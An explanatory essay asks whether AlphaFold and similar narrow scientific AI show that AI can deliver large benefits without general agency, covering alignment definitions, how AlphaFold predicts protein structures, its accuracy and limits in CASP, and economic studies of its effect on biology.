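# AlphaFold and other narrow scientific AI as evidence of benefit without general agency

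## What does AlphaFold's success have to do with AI alignment?

AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Two of its makers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024), they have used AlphaFold2, the 2020 version, to predict the structure of virtually all the 200 million proteins that researchers have identified, and more than two million people in 190 countries have used the system. AlphaFold takes in a sequence, returns a structure and stops, and it appears to have no goals of its own.

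AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Much of its work starts from a worry about what goals a powerful system would pursue. That worry doesn't apply well to AlphaFold, which has been useful without appearing to pursue any goals. The same seems true of AI models that forecast the weather or propose new crystals. People cite such systems as evidence that AI can provide much of its benefit before anyone works out how to give a machine the right intentions. The strength of that evidence depends on some distinctions that are easy to overlook, beginning with the one between narrowness and agency.

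### Narrowness and agency

A narrow AI system is built to turn one kind of input into one kind of output, such as a protein sequence into a protein structure. Agency is the degree to which a system pursues a goal by choosing actions over several steps in response to results. A general agent can plan and act to pursue many kinds of goals in many domains. Narrowness and agency vary independently, so both narrow and broad systems can have a lot of agency or very little.

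| | Little or no agency | More agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | AlphaFold: takes a sequence, returns a structure | A chess engine: compares lines of play and picks moves that lead towards a win |
| **General** | A question-answering chatbot: replies on almost any subject, one answer at a time | A research agent: plans a study, runs searches and code, changes the plan when results come in |

A chess engine can only play chess, but it chooses each move to bring about a later outcome and chooses again after the opponent moves. By contrast, a chatbot that only answers questions can discuss subjects as different as tax law and sonnets, but it does nothing more once it has replied.

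Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give AI systems rough grades from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (the ability to change their surroundings), goal complexity, and generality. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, gets 1 for generality and 3 for autonomy. ChatGPT-3.5, the plain chatbot from 2022, gets 3 for generality and 2 for autonomy. A Waymo driverless car gets 2 for generality and 4 for autonomy, so it is narrower than the chatbot but much more autonomous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that could operate a browser and other software, gets 3 on both.

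These grades are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements, and one of them fits poorly with the table above. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than AlphaGo on goal complexity, 3 to 2, because AlphaGo has a single aim. The chatbot belongs in the low-agency column only if agency is judged by acting over several steps and adjusting to results, rather than by the complexity of the requests a system can handle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not grade AlphaFold, but on their scale an entity that pursues no goal is not an agent at all.

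The label "narrow AI" doesn't capture this difference. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) rates AI systems by performance and breadth, and treats autonomy separately. Its chart of performance against breadth, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), places AlphaFold in the superhuman narrow AI cell with AlphaZero and Stockfish, two chess-playing programs that select moves in order to win. AlphaFold's record is therefore evidence about narrow systems without agency, and doesn't necessarily apply to every system called narrow.

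### Intent alignment and impact alignment

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a deliberately limited definition of alignment, under which an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property intent alignment, a name that distinguishes it from broader senses of "alignment".

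The definition concerns motives, not competence. In Christiano's example, an assistant goes to the shop to buy apples for H because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned, because it is trying to do what H wants. Teaching it more about fruit, or about H, would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

Christiano allows that alignment becomes hard to talk about at very low capabilities, because the question of whether an assistant is aligned with its human operator may have no meaning if it cannot recognise or communicate with that person. AlphaFold cannot recognise an operator either. Yet Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classifies it as superhuman, more accurate at its one task than the most capable scientists. A very capable system can therefore have the same limitation that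 Christiano associated with very low capabilities.

Christiano's other qualification is that it is a mistake to equate a system's motives with its training objective, the score used to adjust the model's parameters during training. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but humans do not generally set out to maximise it. By the same reasoning, we cannot conclude that AlphaFold wants its predictions to be accurate just because DeepMind trained it to make accurate ones. The natural reading of Christiano's definition is that AlphaFold is neither aligned nor misaligned, because it is not trying to do anything.

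A second sense of alignment looks at effects. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, calls an agent impact aligned if it does not take actions that people would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. He defines intent alignment through the agent's behavioural objective, roughly the goal that an ideal observer would infer from watching it act. An agent is intent aligned if the best possible pursuit of that goal would be impact aligned. It is capability robust if it pursues the goal well even in conditions unlike those of its training. The three fit together as follows:

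intent alignment + capability robustness ⇒ impact alignment

In Hubinger's scheme, an agent that has a good aim and pursues it competently in every situation will not do harm. Hubinger says the implication need not run the other way, so a system could have good effects without having aligned intentions. AlphaFold is a candidate for such a system.

Hubinger's scheme leaves two questions open. A reviewer on the forum where his post appeared described a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a catastrophic AI system, and could not say in what sense this researcher fails to be capability robust. If the researcher is robust, good intentions and competence are not enough for good effects. The terms also may not apply to AlphaFold, because Hubinger defines them for agents. One could still infer a behavioural objective from AlphaFold's outputs, such as "return the correct structure", and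 call AlphaFold intent aligned because perfect pursuit of that objective harms nobody. That reading preserves the link between good intentions and good effects, but it makes "intention" mean very little.

Hubinger's definition of impact alignment is also easy to meet, since a stone meets it. An argument about benefit requires a stronger version, in which a system is impact aligned if people would judge its actual effects to be good, regardless of what, if anything, it is trying to do.

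AlphaFold shows that good outcomes from AI don't always require good intentions in the AI. A pocket calculator shows the same thing, and Christiano never claimed otherwise. The case for working on intent alignment is that a capable agent with the wrong aim does damage, and does more of it the more capable it is. Christiano's alignment problem is about powerful AI systems, and on AXRP he had in mind systems that would do everything people now do for one another. AlphaFold is more interesting than a calculator because it solved a problem that had defeated researchers for fifty years, which makes it reasonable to wonder how much else AI could do without good intentions.

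### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AlphaFold and some other narrow scientific systems have brought large benefits.
2. These systems have no goals of their own, meaning that a running system does not select its outputs to bring about some outcome in the world.
3. Many other valuable problems are like the ones these systems solved.
4. So much of the benefit that people hope for from AI does not depend on giving AI systems aligned intentions.

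The writer Karl von Wendt argues in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* (2023) that specialised systems such as AlphaFold, working with one another and with people, could achieve almost anything for humanity without the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). By contrast, Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, which uses AlphaFold, has said that current AI capabilities are tiny compared with the scientific research still to do (Fortune, 2026).

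Ricks's remark is aimed at premise 3, which the argument depends on most. Premises 1 and 2 concern a handful of existing systems that people can inspect, while premise 3 is a generalisation about problems that nobody has yet solved. The "much" in the conclusion can be no better supported than the "many" in premise 3.

The argument also moves intentions from the machine to the people who build and use it. People decided that protein structure was worth predicting, and people choose which protein to look up and what to do with the answer. Von Wendt likewise says that narrow AI mostly works only in combination with humans who set it a problem and apply the results. He concludes that controlling narrow AI means controlling the people who build and use it, which he calls difficult but probably not impossible. The conclusion in step 4 is therefore only about the machine's intentions. A malicious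 user is still as dangerous as before, and perhaps better equipped.

### Existence, extension and sufficiency

People draw conclusions of very different strength from AlphaFold. The most modest, the existence claim, is that some large benefits have come from AI systems with no goals of their own. AlphaFold alone can prove this, provided that its benefit is large and it has no goals. Evidence for the benefit would be a drug that chemists found sooner, or an experiment that a laboratory no longer had to run, because of AlphaFold's predictions. Evidence against the claim would be a finding that the predictions changed little in practice, or that AlphaFold does steer towards outcomes.

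The usage figures that people usually quote fall somewhat short of showing how much scientists have benefited. The academy counted two million users. *AI is transforming science* (Manyika and Hassabis, 2026) reports more than three million researchers by February 2026, over a third of them in low- and middle-income countries, though this figure comes from two executives of the company that built the system. Use on this scale makes it likely that scientists find AlphaFold worth having, but it doesn't measure what they gained from it. Even the academy wrote largely about potential when it announced the prize.

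Even if the existence claim holds, AlphaFold's success is equally compatible with systems of this kind solving ten important problems or ten thousand. The extension claim, that such systems can solve many more valuable problems, needs evidence from other problems. The best support would be a run of successes in fields that have little in common with protein chemistry. Ideally, the problems would be chosen before the results were known, because a list of successes compiled afterwards gives little information about how often the approach fails.

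Manyika and Hassabis give a list of the weaker kind. It includes AlphaGenome, which predicts which mutations are driving a cancer; a model that has performed 600,000 screenings for diabetic retinopathy, a preventable cause of blindness; and river-flood forecasts for places where more than two billion people live. The wide range of uses gives the list some weight, but a commentary calling for wider access to AI tools is unlikely to report failures. The list also includes AI co-scientist, a system that generates research hypotheses and is closer to the research agent in the table than to AlphaFold. Manyika and Hassabis present AlphaFold as the first proof of what AI can do for science, but they don't treat its narrowness as important.

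Evidence against the extension claim would be a set of important problems on which serious attempts at a narrow system had failed, for instance because the data did not exist or because nobody could say what a correct answer looked like. Ricks's complaint suggests there may be such problems but doesn't establish it. It is one executive's judgement of what AI can do now, and it leaves open whether the remaining research needs agents or just more and better predictors.

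The boldest conclusion, the sufficiency claim, is that narrow systems in human hands can deliver enough of AI's benefit that people could delay or forgo general agents. This does not follow even from a generous version of the extension claim, because narrow systems might solve a thousand important problems while the remaining ones matter more, or general agents might have solved the same thousand decades sooner. Supporting the sufficiency claim requires comparing what experts achieve with narrow tools to what general agents would add. It would be strong evidence against the claim if agents solved a major problem that well-equipped experts had no prospect of solving in reasonable time.

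Its defenders concede part of this. Von Wendt accepts that no collection of narrow systems would match a single self-improving AGI, and that building them all might be harder and cost more. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre writes that people who did without AGI "may lose surprisingly little", but he counts the longer wait for cures as a real loss. His claim is easier to defend than the sufficiency claim, because the "Tool AI" he would keep includes general systems, such as models that answer questions on any subject without acting on their own. Evidence that these tools are enough would therefore not show that narrow systems like AlphaFold are enough.

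Whether the benefit is "enough" also depends on how dangerous people think AGI would be. Von Wendt believes that a misaligned AGI would almost certainly destroy humanity's future, and on that view it is worth settling for even a modest share of AI's benefit to avoid the risk. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower could agree with him about everything narrow systems can and cannot do and still reject the sufficiency claim.

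## How does AlphaFold predict a protein's structure, and how accurate is it?

AlphaFold supports the claim that AI can be beneficial without general agency only if its predictions are accurate enough to be useful and the running program does nothing but predict. Both conditions depend on how AlphaFold works.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue, and the order of the residues is the protein's sequence. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape. The positions of the atoms in that shape are the protein's structure, which largely determines what the protein can do. For example, myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, folds to leave a pocket for an iron-containing molecule, and the shape of the pocket lets the iron pick up oxygen and release it again, as Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally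 for open-source protein-folding models* explains.

Laboratories can quickly read a protein's sequence from DNA, but finding its structure is slow. In the conventional method, researchers crystallize the protein and work out where its atoms are from how the crystals scatter X-rays. A single structure takes months to years of work, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper that describes AlphaFold 2. By then, experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that even in human proteins, experimental structures covered only 17% of the amino acids. Experimenters deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data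 Bank (PDB), which became AlphaFold's training data.

### Evidence from related proteins

AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on clues from evolution to predict a protein's structure, although its designers also built some geometry into the network. The other approach, simulating the physical forces on the atoms, is computationally intractable even for proteins of moderate size.

Given a sequence, AlphaFold first uses standard search programs to find the sequences of related proteins, mostly from other organisms. One of the databases it searches, the Big Fantastic Database, covers about 2.2 billion sequences. The programs line up these sequences in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one row for each sequence and one column for each position in the chain. If the PDB has structures for close relatives, AlphaFold can use a few as templates.

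The alignment is useful because mutations at positions that touch each other tend to come in pairs. Here is an invented example, showing three positions in a protein and three of its relatives:

| | Position 12 | Position 30 | Position 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target protein | lysine | leucine | glutamate |
| Relative 1 | lysine | valine | glutamate |
| Relative 2 | glutamate | leucine | lysine |
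| Relative 3 | glutamate | valine | lysine |

Lysine carries a positive charge and glutamate a negative one. Whenever position 12 has one of them, position 47 has the other. If the two positions varied independently, we would expect about half the rows to contain two lysines or two glutamates, but none does. The two residues are 35 places apart in the chain, but they probably sit next to each other in the folded protein, where their opposite charges attract and help hold the fold together. A mutation that put glutamate at position 12 would have brought two negative charges together, and a second mutation that put lysine at position 47 would have restored the attraction. Position 30 varies independently of the other two, so there is no evidence here that it is near either.

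Four sequences are very weak evidence. If relatives 2 and 3 are closely related, they may have inherited both changes from one ancestor, and a single coincidence would explain the pattern. To explain the same pattern across hundreds of diverse relatives, the coincidence would have to happen many times. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy dropped substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, and that having more than about 100 improved it only slightly.

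### From the alignment to the atoms

AlphaFold interprets the alignment with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network learned how to do this from known structures, rather than counting pairs as in the example. Its larger part, the Evoformer, works on two tables of numbers. The first represents the alignment. The second has an entry for every pair of residues, which comes to encode how the two relate in space. The Evoformer updates both tables in 48 successive blocks of computation.

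Each block updates the pair table by multiplying values from the alignment table. Suppose the network represented lysine and leucine as +1, and glutamate and valine as −1. For positions 12 and 47 in the example, the product is −1 in every row, so the sum is −4. For positions 12 and 30, the products are +1, −1, −1 and +1, so the sum is 0. A sum far from zero indicates that the two positions vary together. The real network uses many learned numbers for each residue, but it also adds up products over the sequences.

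Other updates use geometry. If residue A is 5 ångströms from residue B, and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 ångströms apart. (An ångström, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) The Evoformer therefore revises the entry for each pair of residues using the triangles that the pair forms with every third residue. This helps the network find relationships that could all hold in one three-dimensional object. The pair table also influences how the network processes the alignment in the next step, so each table helps correct the other.

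The second part of the network, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It starts with every residue at the same point and facing the same way, then repeatedly shifts and turns each one as a rigid body. Each residue can move independently of its neighbours, even if this temporarily breaks the chain, so the module can correct one stretch without moving everything attached to it. The module also predicts the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the protein's backbone and distinguish one amino acid from another. Finally, a conventional physics program repairs unrealistic bonds and clashes between atoms, though this doesn't make the structure more accurate on the usual measures.

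Before that final clean-up, AlphaFold feeds its results back into the network and runs the whole computation again, a procedure called recycling. To see how the predicted structure changes during these passes, Jumper and colleagues trained an additional structure module for every Evoformer block, which gave them 192 intermediate structures over four passes. The correct shape of one protein, LmrP, appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the predicted shape changed several times and settled only near the end.

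### Training and confidence scores

DeepMind trained the network on PDB structures released up to 30 April 2018. The main score in its training objective is the frame-aligned point error (FAPE). To calculate it, the training program lays the predicted structure over the true one so that a chosen residue has the same position and orientation in both. It measures how far every atom is from its true position, and repeats this for each residue in turn:

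FAPE = average over all residues k and atoms i of min(d(k, i), c)

Here d(k, i) is the error in the position of atom i when the program aligns the structures on residue k, and c is a cap that prevents a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the score. The full training objective adds other tasks, such as filling in entries that the program has hidden in the alignment.

The PDB is a small training set, so DeepMind also trained AlphaFold on its own predictions. A first version of the network predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences. The team kept the more confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from them and one quarter from the PDB. This considerably improved accuracy, even though it could have taught the new network the first one's mistakes.

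AlphaFold 2 is trained to predict structures that look like those in the PDB, which usually means the correct structure. Some proteins fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing molecule in myoglobin's pocket. AlphaFold 2 can predict the folded shape of such a protein even though its input includes no haem, because that is the shape experimenters would have deposited. So its prediction may not match the protein's shape in every condition inside a living cell.

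AlphaFold also learns to estimate its own errors. It gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how well the distances between that residue and its neighbours will match an experimental structure. Jumper and colleagues compared the scores with measured accuracy on 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the training data, and fitted a line:

measured accuracy = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

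A chain with a confidence score of 90 should have a measured accuracy of about 88.6, so the scores were nearly right on average. But the correlation was 0.76, so the score for any one protein could be considerably off.

### What happens at run time

AlphaFold 2's parameters stay fixed when a biologist uses it. The biologist enters a sequence, the search programs collect the alignment and any templates, and five separately trained versions of the network each compute a structure. The program keeps the structure with the highest confidence score, returns its coordinates and scores, and stops. Excluding the database search, one version running on a single graphics processor takes about a minute for a protein of 384 residues and about two hours for one of 2,500.

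During recycling, the network only revises its own earlier prediction. It receives no information from the outside world between passes and no feedback on whether the final structure was right. Recycling therefore differs from the step-by-step adjustment characteristic of agency, although the two look a little alike.

### The blind test

The standard test of structure prediction programs is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has run every two years since 1994. Experimenters who are about to publish a protein's structure give its sequence to the organisers, who pass it to the competing teams. The teams submit their predictions before the structure becomes public, and independent assessors compare the two. Because teams can't train a program on the answers or report only the proteins on which it did well, a CASP result is much better evidence of how well a program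 predicts structures than a developer's list of successes. Progress in the contest was slow from the mid-1990s until 2016, and programs still could not predict the structures of difficult proteins, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*.

AlphaFold 2 entered the fourteenth round, CASP14, in 2020. The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square deviation. Assessors superimpose the prediction on the experimental structure, measure the distance d between the two positions of each residue's central carbon atom, and calculate √((d₁² + … + dₙ²)/n), where n is the number of residues. Across 87 protein domains, which are sections of a protein that fold as units, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. With all atoms included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each structure, which removes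 some experimental artefacts but also some genuine prediction mistakes.

CASP also uses the global distance test (GDT), which *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* defines as the average of the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions. If those percentages were 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score would be about 84. *Where to From Here?* reports that AlphaFold scored above 90, a level comparable with experimental accuracy, on about 70% of the targets. In the overall ranking, which sums each team's results across targets, AlphaFold had 244.0 points and the runner-up, BAKER, had 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

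DeepMind also tested AlphaFold on 3,144 chains added to the PDB after the training cut-off, with no close match in the training set. The median backbone error was 1.46 Å, about 50% higher than at CASP. The error was higher partly because this test used whole chains, and a program can predict each domain correctly but position the domains incorrectly relative to each other.

### AlphaFold 3 and the later contests

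*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the next version. AlphaFold 2 handles only proteins, but proteins do much of their work by binding to other things. AlphaFold 3 also accepts DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, including many drugs, and predicts how they all fit together.

For AlphaFold 3, DeepMind replaced the Evoformer with a simpler module, the Pairformer, which works only on the table of pairs, according to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*. The larger change is that the system now places atoms using diffusion, a technique also common in image generators. During training, the program adds random noise to the positions of atoms in known structures, and the network learns to remove it. To make a prediction, it starts with a random cloud of atoms and removes noise step by step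 until a structure remains, according to *Review of AlphaFold 3*. Different random clouds can lead to different structures, so users can generate many candidates for the same molecule and choose among them. As with AlphaFold 2, the input is a description of the molecules and the output is a set of coordinates.

CASP16, in 2024, was the first round in which teams could use AlphaFold 3. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best predictions for single proteins got the overall fold right for every target. Teams that used AlphaFold 3 did better than teams that used only AlphaFold 2, but progress since the previous round was slight. Most teams were also poor at picking the best of their own predictions.

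*Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that, for complexes of several proteins, the leading teams clearly beat AlphaFold's default settings by improving the alignments, entering parts of sequences instead of whole ones, and generating very large numbers of candidate structures. Some of the accuracy that people attribute to AlphaFold therefore depends on the skill of the person running it.

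CASP's organisers write in *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) that accuracy jumped for single proteins in 2020 and for complexes in 2022, and that the 2024 results suggest a plateau. They designed CASP17 around the problems on which deep learning still does badly. The results came out at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins and for immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects from the structures they produce. The supercomputer centre supplied this information, which includes rankings but no accuracy scores. A team can come first on a problem even if every team does badly on it,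 so these rankings don't show that the plateau has ended.

### Where the predictions go wrong

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) checked AlphaFold's confident predictions by comparing 102 predictions with electron density maps, which show where a crystal's electrons are, and hence its atoms. The correlation between prediction and map averaged 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the structures experimenters had deposited in the PDB.

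Two experiments on the same protein don't agree perfectly either, because the way the molecules pack in a crystal can alter their shape. The researchers therefore also compared pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms. The central carbon atoms in these pairs differed by a median of 0.3 Å. AlphaFold's errors were larger, and depended on the confidence score:

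| Confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The confidence scores are clearly informative, since errors grow steadily as confidence falls. But even in the highest band, one residue in ten was more than 2 Å out. Among side chains with moderate to high confidence, 7% were clearly incompatible with the experimental data, compared with 2% for the pairs of experimental structures. The proportion was also 7% among the 733 residues that the original publications had mentioned by name, often because of their role in the protein's function, so AlphaFold was no more reliable at the places biologists cared about most.

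Whether such errors matter depends on the use. Paul Adams, one of the researchers, said in an account from Berkeley Lab that the predictions are very useful for comparing proteins across evolution but can't substitute for experiments when a chemist wants to see how a drug fits its target. Only 36% of residues in human proteins reach the top confidence band, compared with 73% in the bacterium *E. coli*. Many of the remaining human residues probably belong to stretches with no fixed shape, so a low score there may be correct.

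Proteins that take several shapes cause a different kind of error. AlphaFold 2 normally returns one structure, while a real protein may change shape when it binds to a partner or when part of it is missing. In one CASP16 target, most teams missed the position of a loop that probably moves when the protein meets its partner. Another target was a fragment of a protein from a bird virus. Most teams predicted that one end would form a long helix, but in the experiment it had folded back and joined a flat sheet, probably because the experimenters had cut the chain short. Yuan and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2 is insensitive to cuts and mutations of this kind, and tends to give the structure of the natural protein regardless. This could easily mislead a biologist who wants to know what a mutation does to a protein.

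AlphaFold and its successors are also less accurate on molecules unlike those in their training data. CASP's organisers write that deep learning often falls short of experimental accuracy for small molecules bound to proteins, especially where there are few similar examples. At CASP16, deep learning was usually no better than older methods for RNA and DNA, and both failed badly when no related structure was available.

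Antibodies are harder still, and the organisers call them a major failure area. This is partly because the method uses paired mutations, the matching changes found in the sequences of two proteins that have worked together for millions of years. An antibody develops within one person or animal in response to a particular infection, so it has no such history with its target, and an alignment won't contain these matching changes. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* describes two attempts to get around this: generating very large numbers of candidate structures, and replacing the Evoformer with AlphaFold 3's Pairformer, which does not rely on paired mutations.

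## What has AlphaFold changed in biology and medicine?

In July 2021 Google DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 2 and, with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, opened a free database of about 365,000 predicted protein structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later the database held more than 200 million. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, by the economists Hill and Stein (2026), experimenters had solved roughly 130,000 distinct structures in the previous fifty years.

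Neither the size of the database nor its three million users can show whether biologists learned more or patients got better treatment. Economists have only recently had enough data to study this.

### A billion years of research

DeepMind does offer an estimate of the benefit. Google DeepMind's *Impact stories*, a web page of users' accounts, credits the database with saving "up to 1 billion" research years. The company shows no working, but the figure is what you get by allowing five years for each structure:

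200 million structures × 5 years per structure = 1 billion years

Five years per structure is a high estimate. In *AlphaFold*, an article marking the system's fifth anniversary, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) write that a structure often took a year or more, and they claim a total of only "hundreds of millions of years". A bigger problem with such totals is that nobody would have set out to solve most of these proteins. Hill and Stein put the cost of one experimental structure at around $100,000 or more, so 200 million of them would have cost at least $20 trillion. Most of the proteins have also attracted little interest. Even in Swiss-Prot, a curated catalogue of the more important proteins, Hill and Stein found that only 14% were the subject of at least one paper between 2017 and 2024, excluding papers that reported a structure.

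We have to measure a saving against what people would otherwise have done. By Hill and Stein's count, which leaves out near-duplicates, experimenters were depositing about 8,500 protein structures a year in the Protein Data Bank. Suppose AlphaFold had made all of that work unnecessary for five years, and each structure really took five years of someone's time. The saving would be:

8,500 structures a year × 5 years × 5 years per structure ≈ 210,000 years

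That is roughly a five-thousandth of DeepMind's figure, and it assumes that experimenters stopped work, which they didn't.

However, this calculation leaves out researchers who could never have solved a structure themselves. Hill and Stein describe Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who studies fertilisation in zebrafish. Her group had found that fertilisation depends on Bouncer, a protein on the surface of the egg, but did not know how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. This led the group to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that Bouncer recognises, which they then confirmed by experiment. This benefit is hard to express in years saved, since the group might never have had the idea without the prediction.

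### Experiments after AlphaFold

Hill and Stein counted about 61,600 protein structures that experimenters deposited between 2017 and early 2024. The rate stayed the same or rose slightly after AlphaFold's predictions became free in July 2021, which suggests that the predictions do not replace experiments. Leading journals also went on publishing experimental structures as often as before. Over 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the period came from data collected after the release, so experimenters were not just finishing old projects. They also had not shifted much toward proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, since the average AlphaFold confidence score of the proteins they worked on fell by only one point out of 100.

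One explanation is that structural biologists kept doing the work they were trained to do, whether or not it was still worth the money. Another is that experiments provide information that AlphaFold 2's predictions don't, such as the shape a protein takes when it is bound to a particular drug. The journals' continued interest supports the second explanation, but Hill and Stein don't rule out the first.

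They did find that experimenters were using AlphaFold. In X-ray crystallography, the detector records the strength of the scattered waves but not their phases (how their peaks and troughs line up), and researchers need both to work out where the atoms are. They usually solve this by molecular replacement, which starts from the known structure of a similar protein and adjusts it to fit the data. The two proteins must usually share at least 30% of their sequence. Researchers studying a protein with no such relative often had to use slower methods.

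Crystallographers can use a predicted structure as the starting point for molecular replacement when a protein has no solved relative. Before AlphaFold, they used the method about 40 percentage points less often for these proteins than for proteins with a solved relative. By early 2024 the gap was below ten points. When they used the method on a protein without a solved relative and reported the starting structure, that structure came from AlphaFold more than half the time. The timing and the reported starting structures are good evidence that AlphaFold made difficult experiments easier, although experimenters seem to have put the time they saved into other work or harder proteins.

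### Research on neglected proteins

Most biologists use protein structures to study what proteins do, rather than solving structures themselves. Hill and Stein could study AlphaFold's effect on this work by comparing proteins that already had an experimental structure when its predictions came out with proteins that didn't. A prediction added little for the first group, about 8% of the proteins in Swiss-Prot, but it was often the first structural information anyone had for the other 92%.

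Hill and Stein compared how research on the two groups grew, a method known as difference-in-differences. In simplified form, if U₁ and U₂ are the numbers of papers on unsolved proteins before and after the release, and S₁ and S₂ are the same numbers for solved proteins, then:

relative change = (U₂ / U₁) ÷ (S₂ / S₁) − 1

The comparison removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general cut in funding. If papers on solved proteins fell from 1,000 to 900 a year and papers on unsolved proteins rose from 100 to 108, the relative change would be 1.08 ÷ 0.9 − 1, or 20%, even though the total fell. The method therefore shows that research changed direction, but not whether the total amount increased.

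Research on unsolved proteins increased by 16 to 25% relative to solved ones over the period after AlphaFold's release, and by 35 to 40% by 2024. The 16 to 25% estimate fell to 7 to 17% when Hill and Stein treated a protein as solved if even a fairly distant relative had a structure. The two groups had followed similar trends before AlphaFold, so the later difference is less likely to have begun earlier.

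The direction of this effect is better established than its size. If AlphaFold caused all of a 35% rise by prompting new work, about a quarter of the 2024 papers on unsolved proteins would not exist without it. Yet only about 2% of all protein papers that year cited any of the three main AlphaFold papers. The citation rate was about 50% higher for papers on unsolved proteins than for those on solved ones, which suggests that AlphaFold was a cause, but it was still low. Hill and Stein suggest that many biologists use the database without citing it. This is plausible, because looking up a structure can feel too routine to need a reference, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

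### Why adopters gain when the field does not

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, reported much larger effects on experiments. Google DeepMind supported the project, but the Innovation Growth Lab, the policy research group where they work, says it kept control of the methods and conclusions. They compared researchers whose papers cite AlphaFold 2 or work that builds on it with other researchers in structural biology, and tried to match people with similar earlier careers.

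The adopters submitted experimental structures at a 45 to 49% higher rate. They also published more papers (2.5% more for individual researchers and 5.1% more for laboratories), though the laboratory figure was only marginally significant. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in a clinical article, such as a report of a trial in patients.

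This last result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers and laboratories that adopted AlphaFold saw no significant rise in clinical citations to their work overall. Hassabis and colleagues quote the doubling in their anniversary article but leave out the null result. Papers that cite AlphaFold may be about subjects that already interest clinicians. But Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found only 267 clinical publications directly linked to AlphaFold 2, so a real benefit to individual researchers could be too small to detect.

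The rise in structures seems to conflict with Hill and Stein's finding that the total hardly changed, but there are several ways both could be true.

The simplest alternative explanation is selection. A laboratory that has just won a large grant may both adopt new tools and solve more structures, and matching laboratories on past performance won't account for the grant. Hill and Stein cite a 2026 study by Yu which found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they cannot say whether AlphaFold makes researchers more productive or is adopted more often by those who already were.

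Adopters could also gain by displacing other researchers' work. Suppose ten laboratories share an X-ray facility that has time for 100 structures a year, and each solves ten. Two of them adopt AlphaFold, prepare their projects faster and get enough time for 14.5 structures each. The other eight now share the remaining 71, or about nine each. The adopters' output has risen 45%, but the total is still 100. Neither study tests for such displacement, so it is only a possibility.

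The two studies also count different things. Hill and Stein count each structure once and discard near-duplicates from the same team. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson count the structures linked to each researcher, so one structure may count for several of its authors. If adopters work in larger teams, their individual counts can rise without any extra structures.

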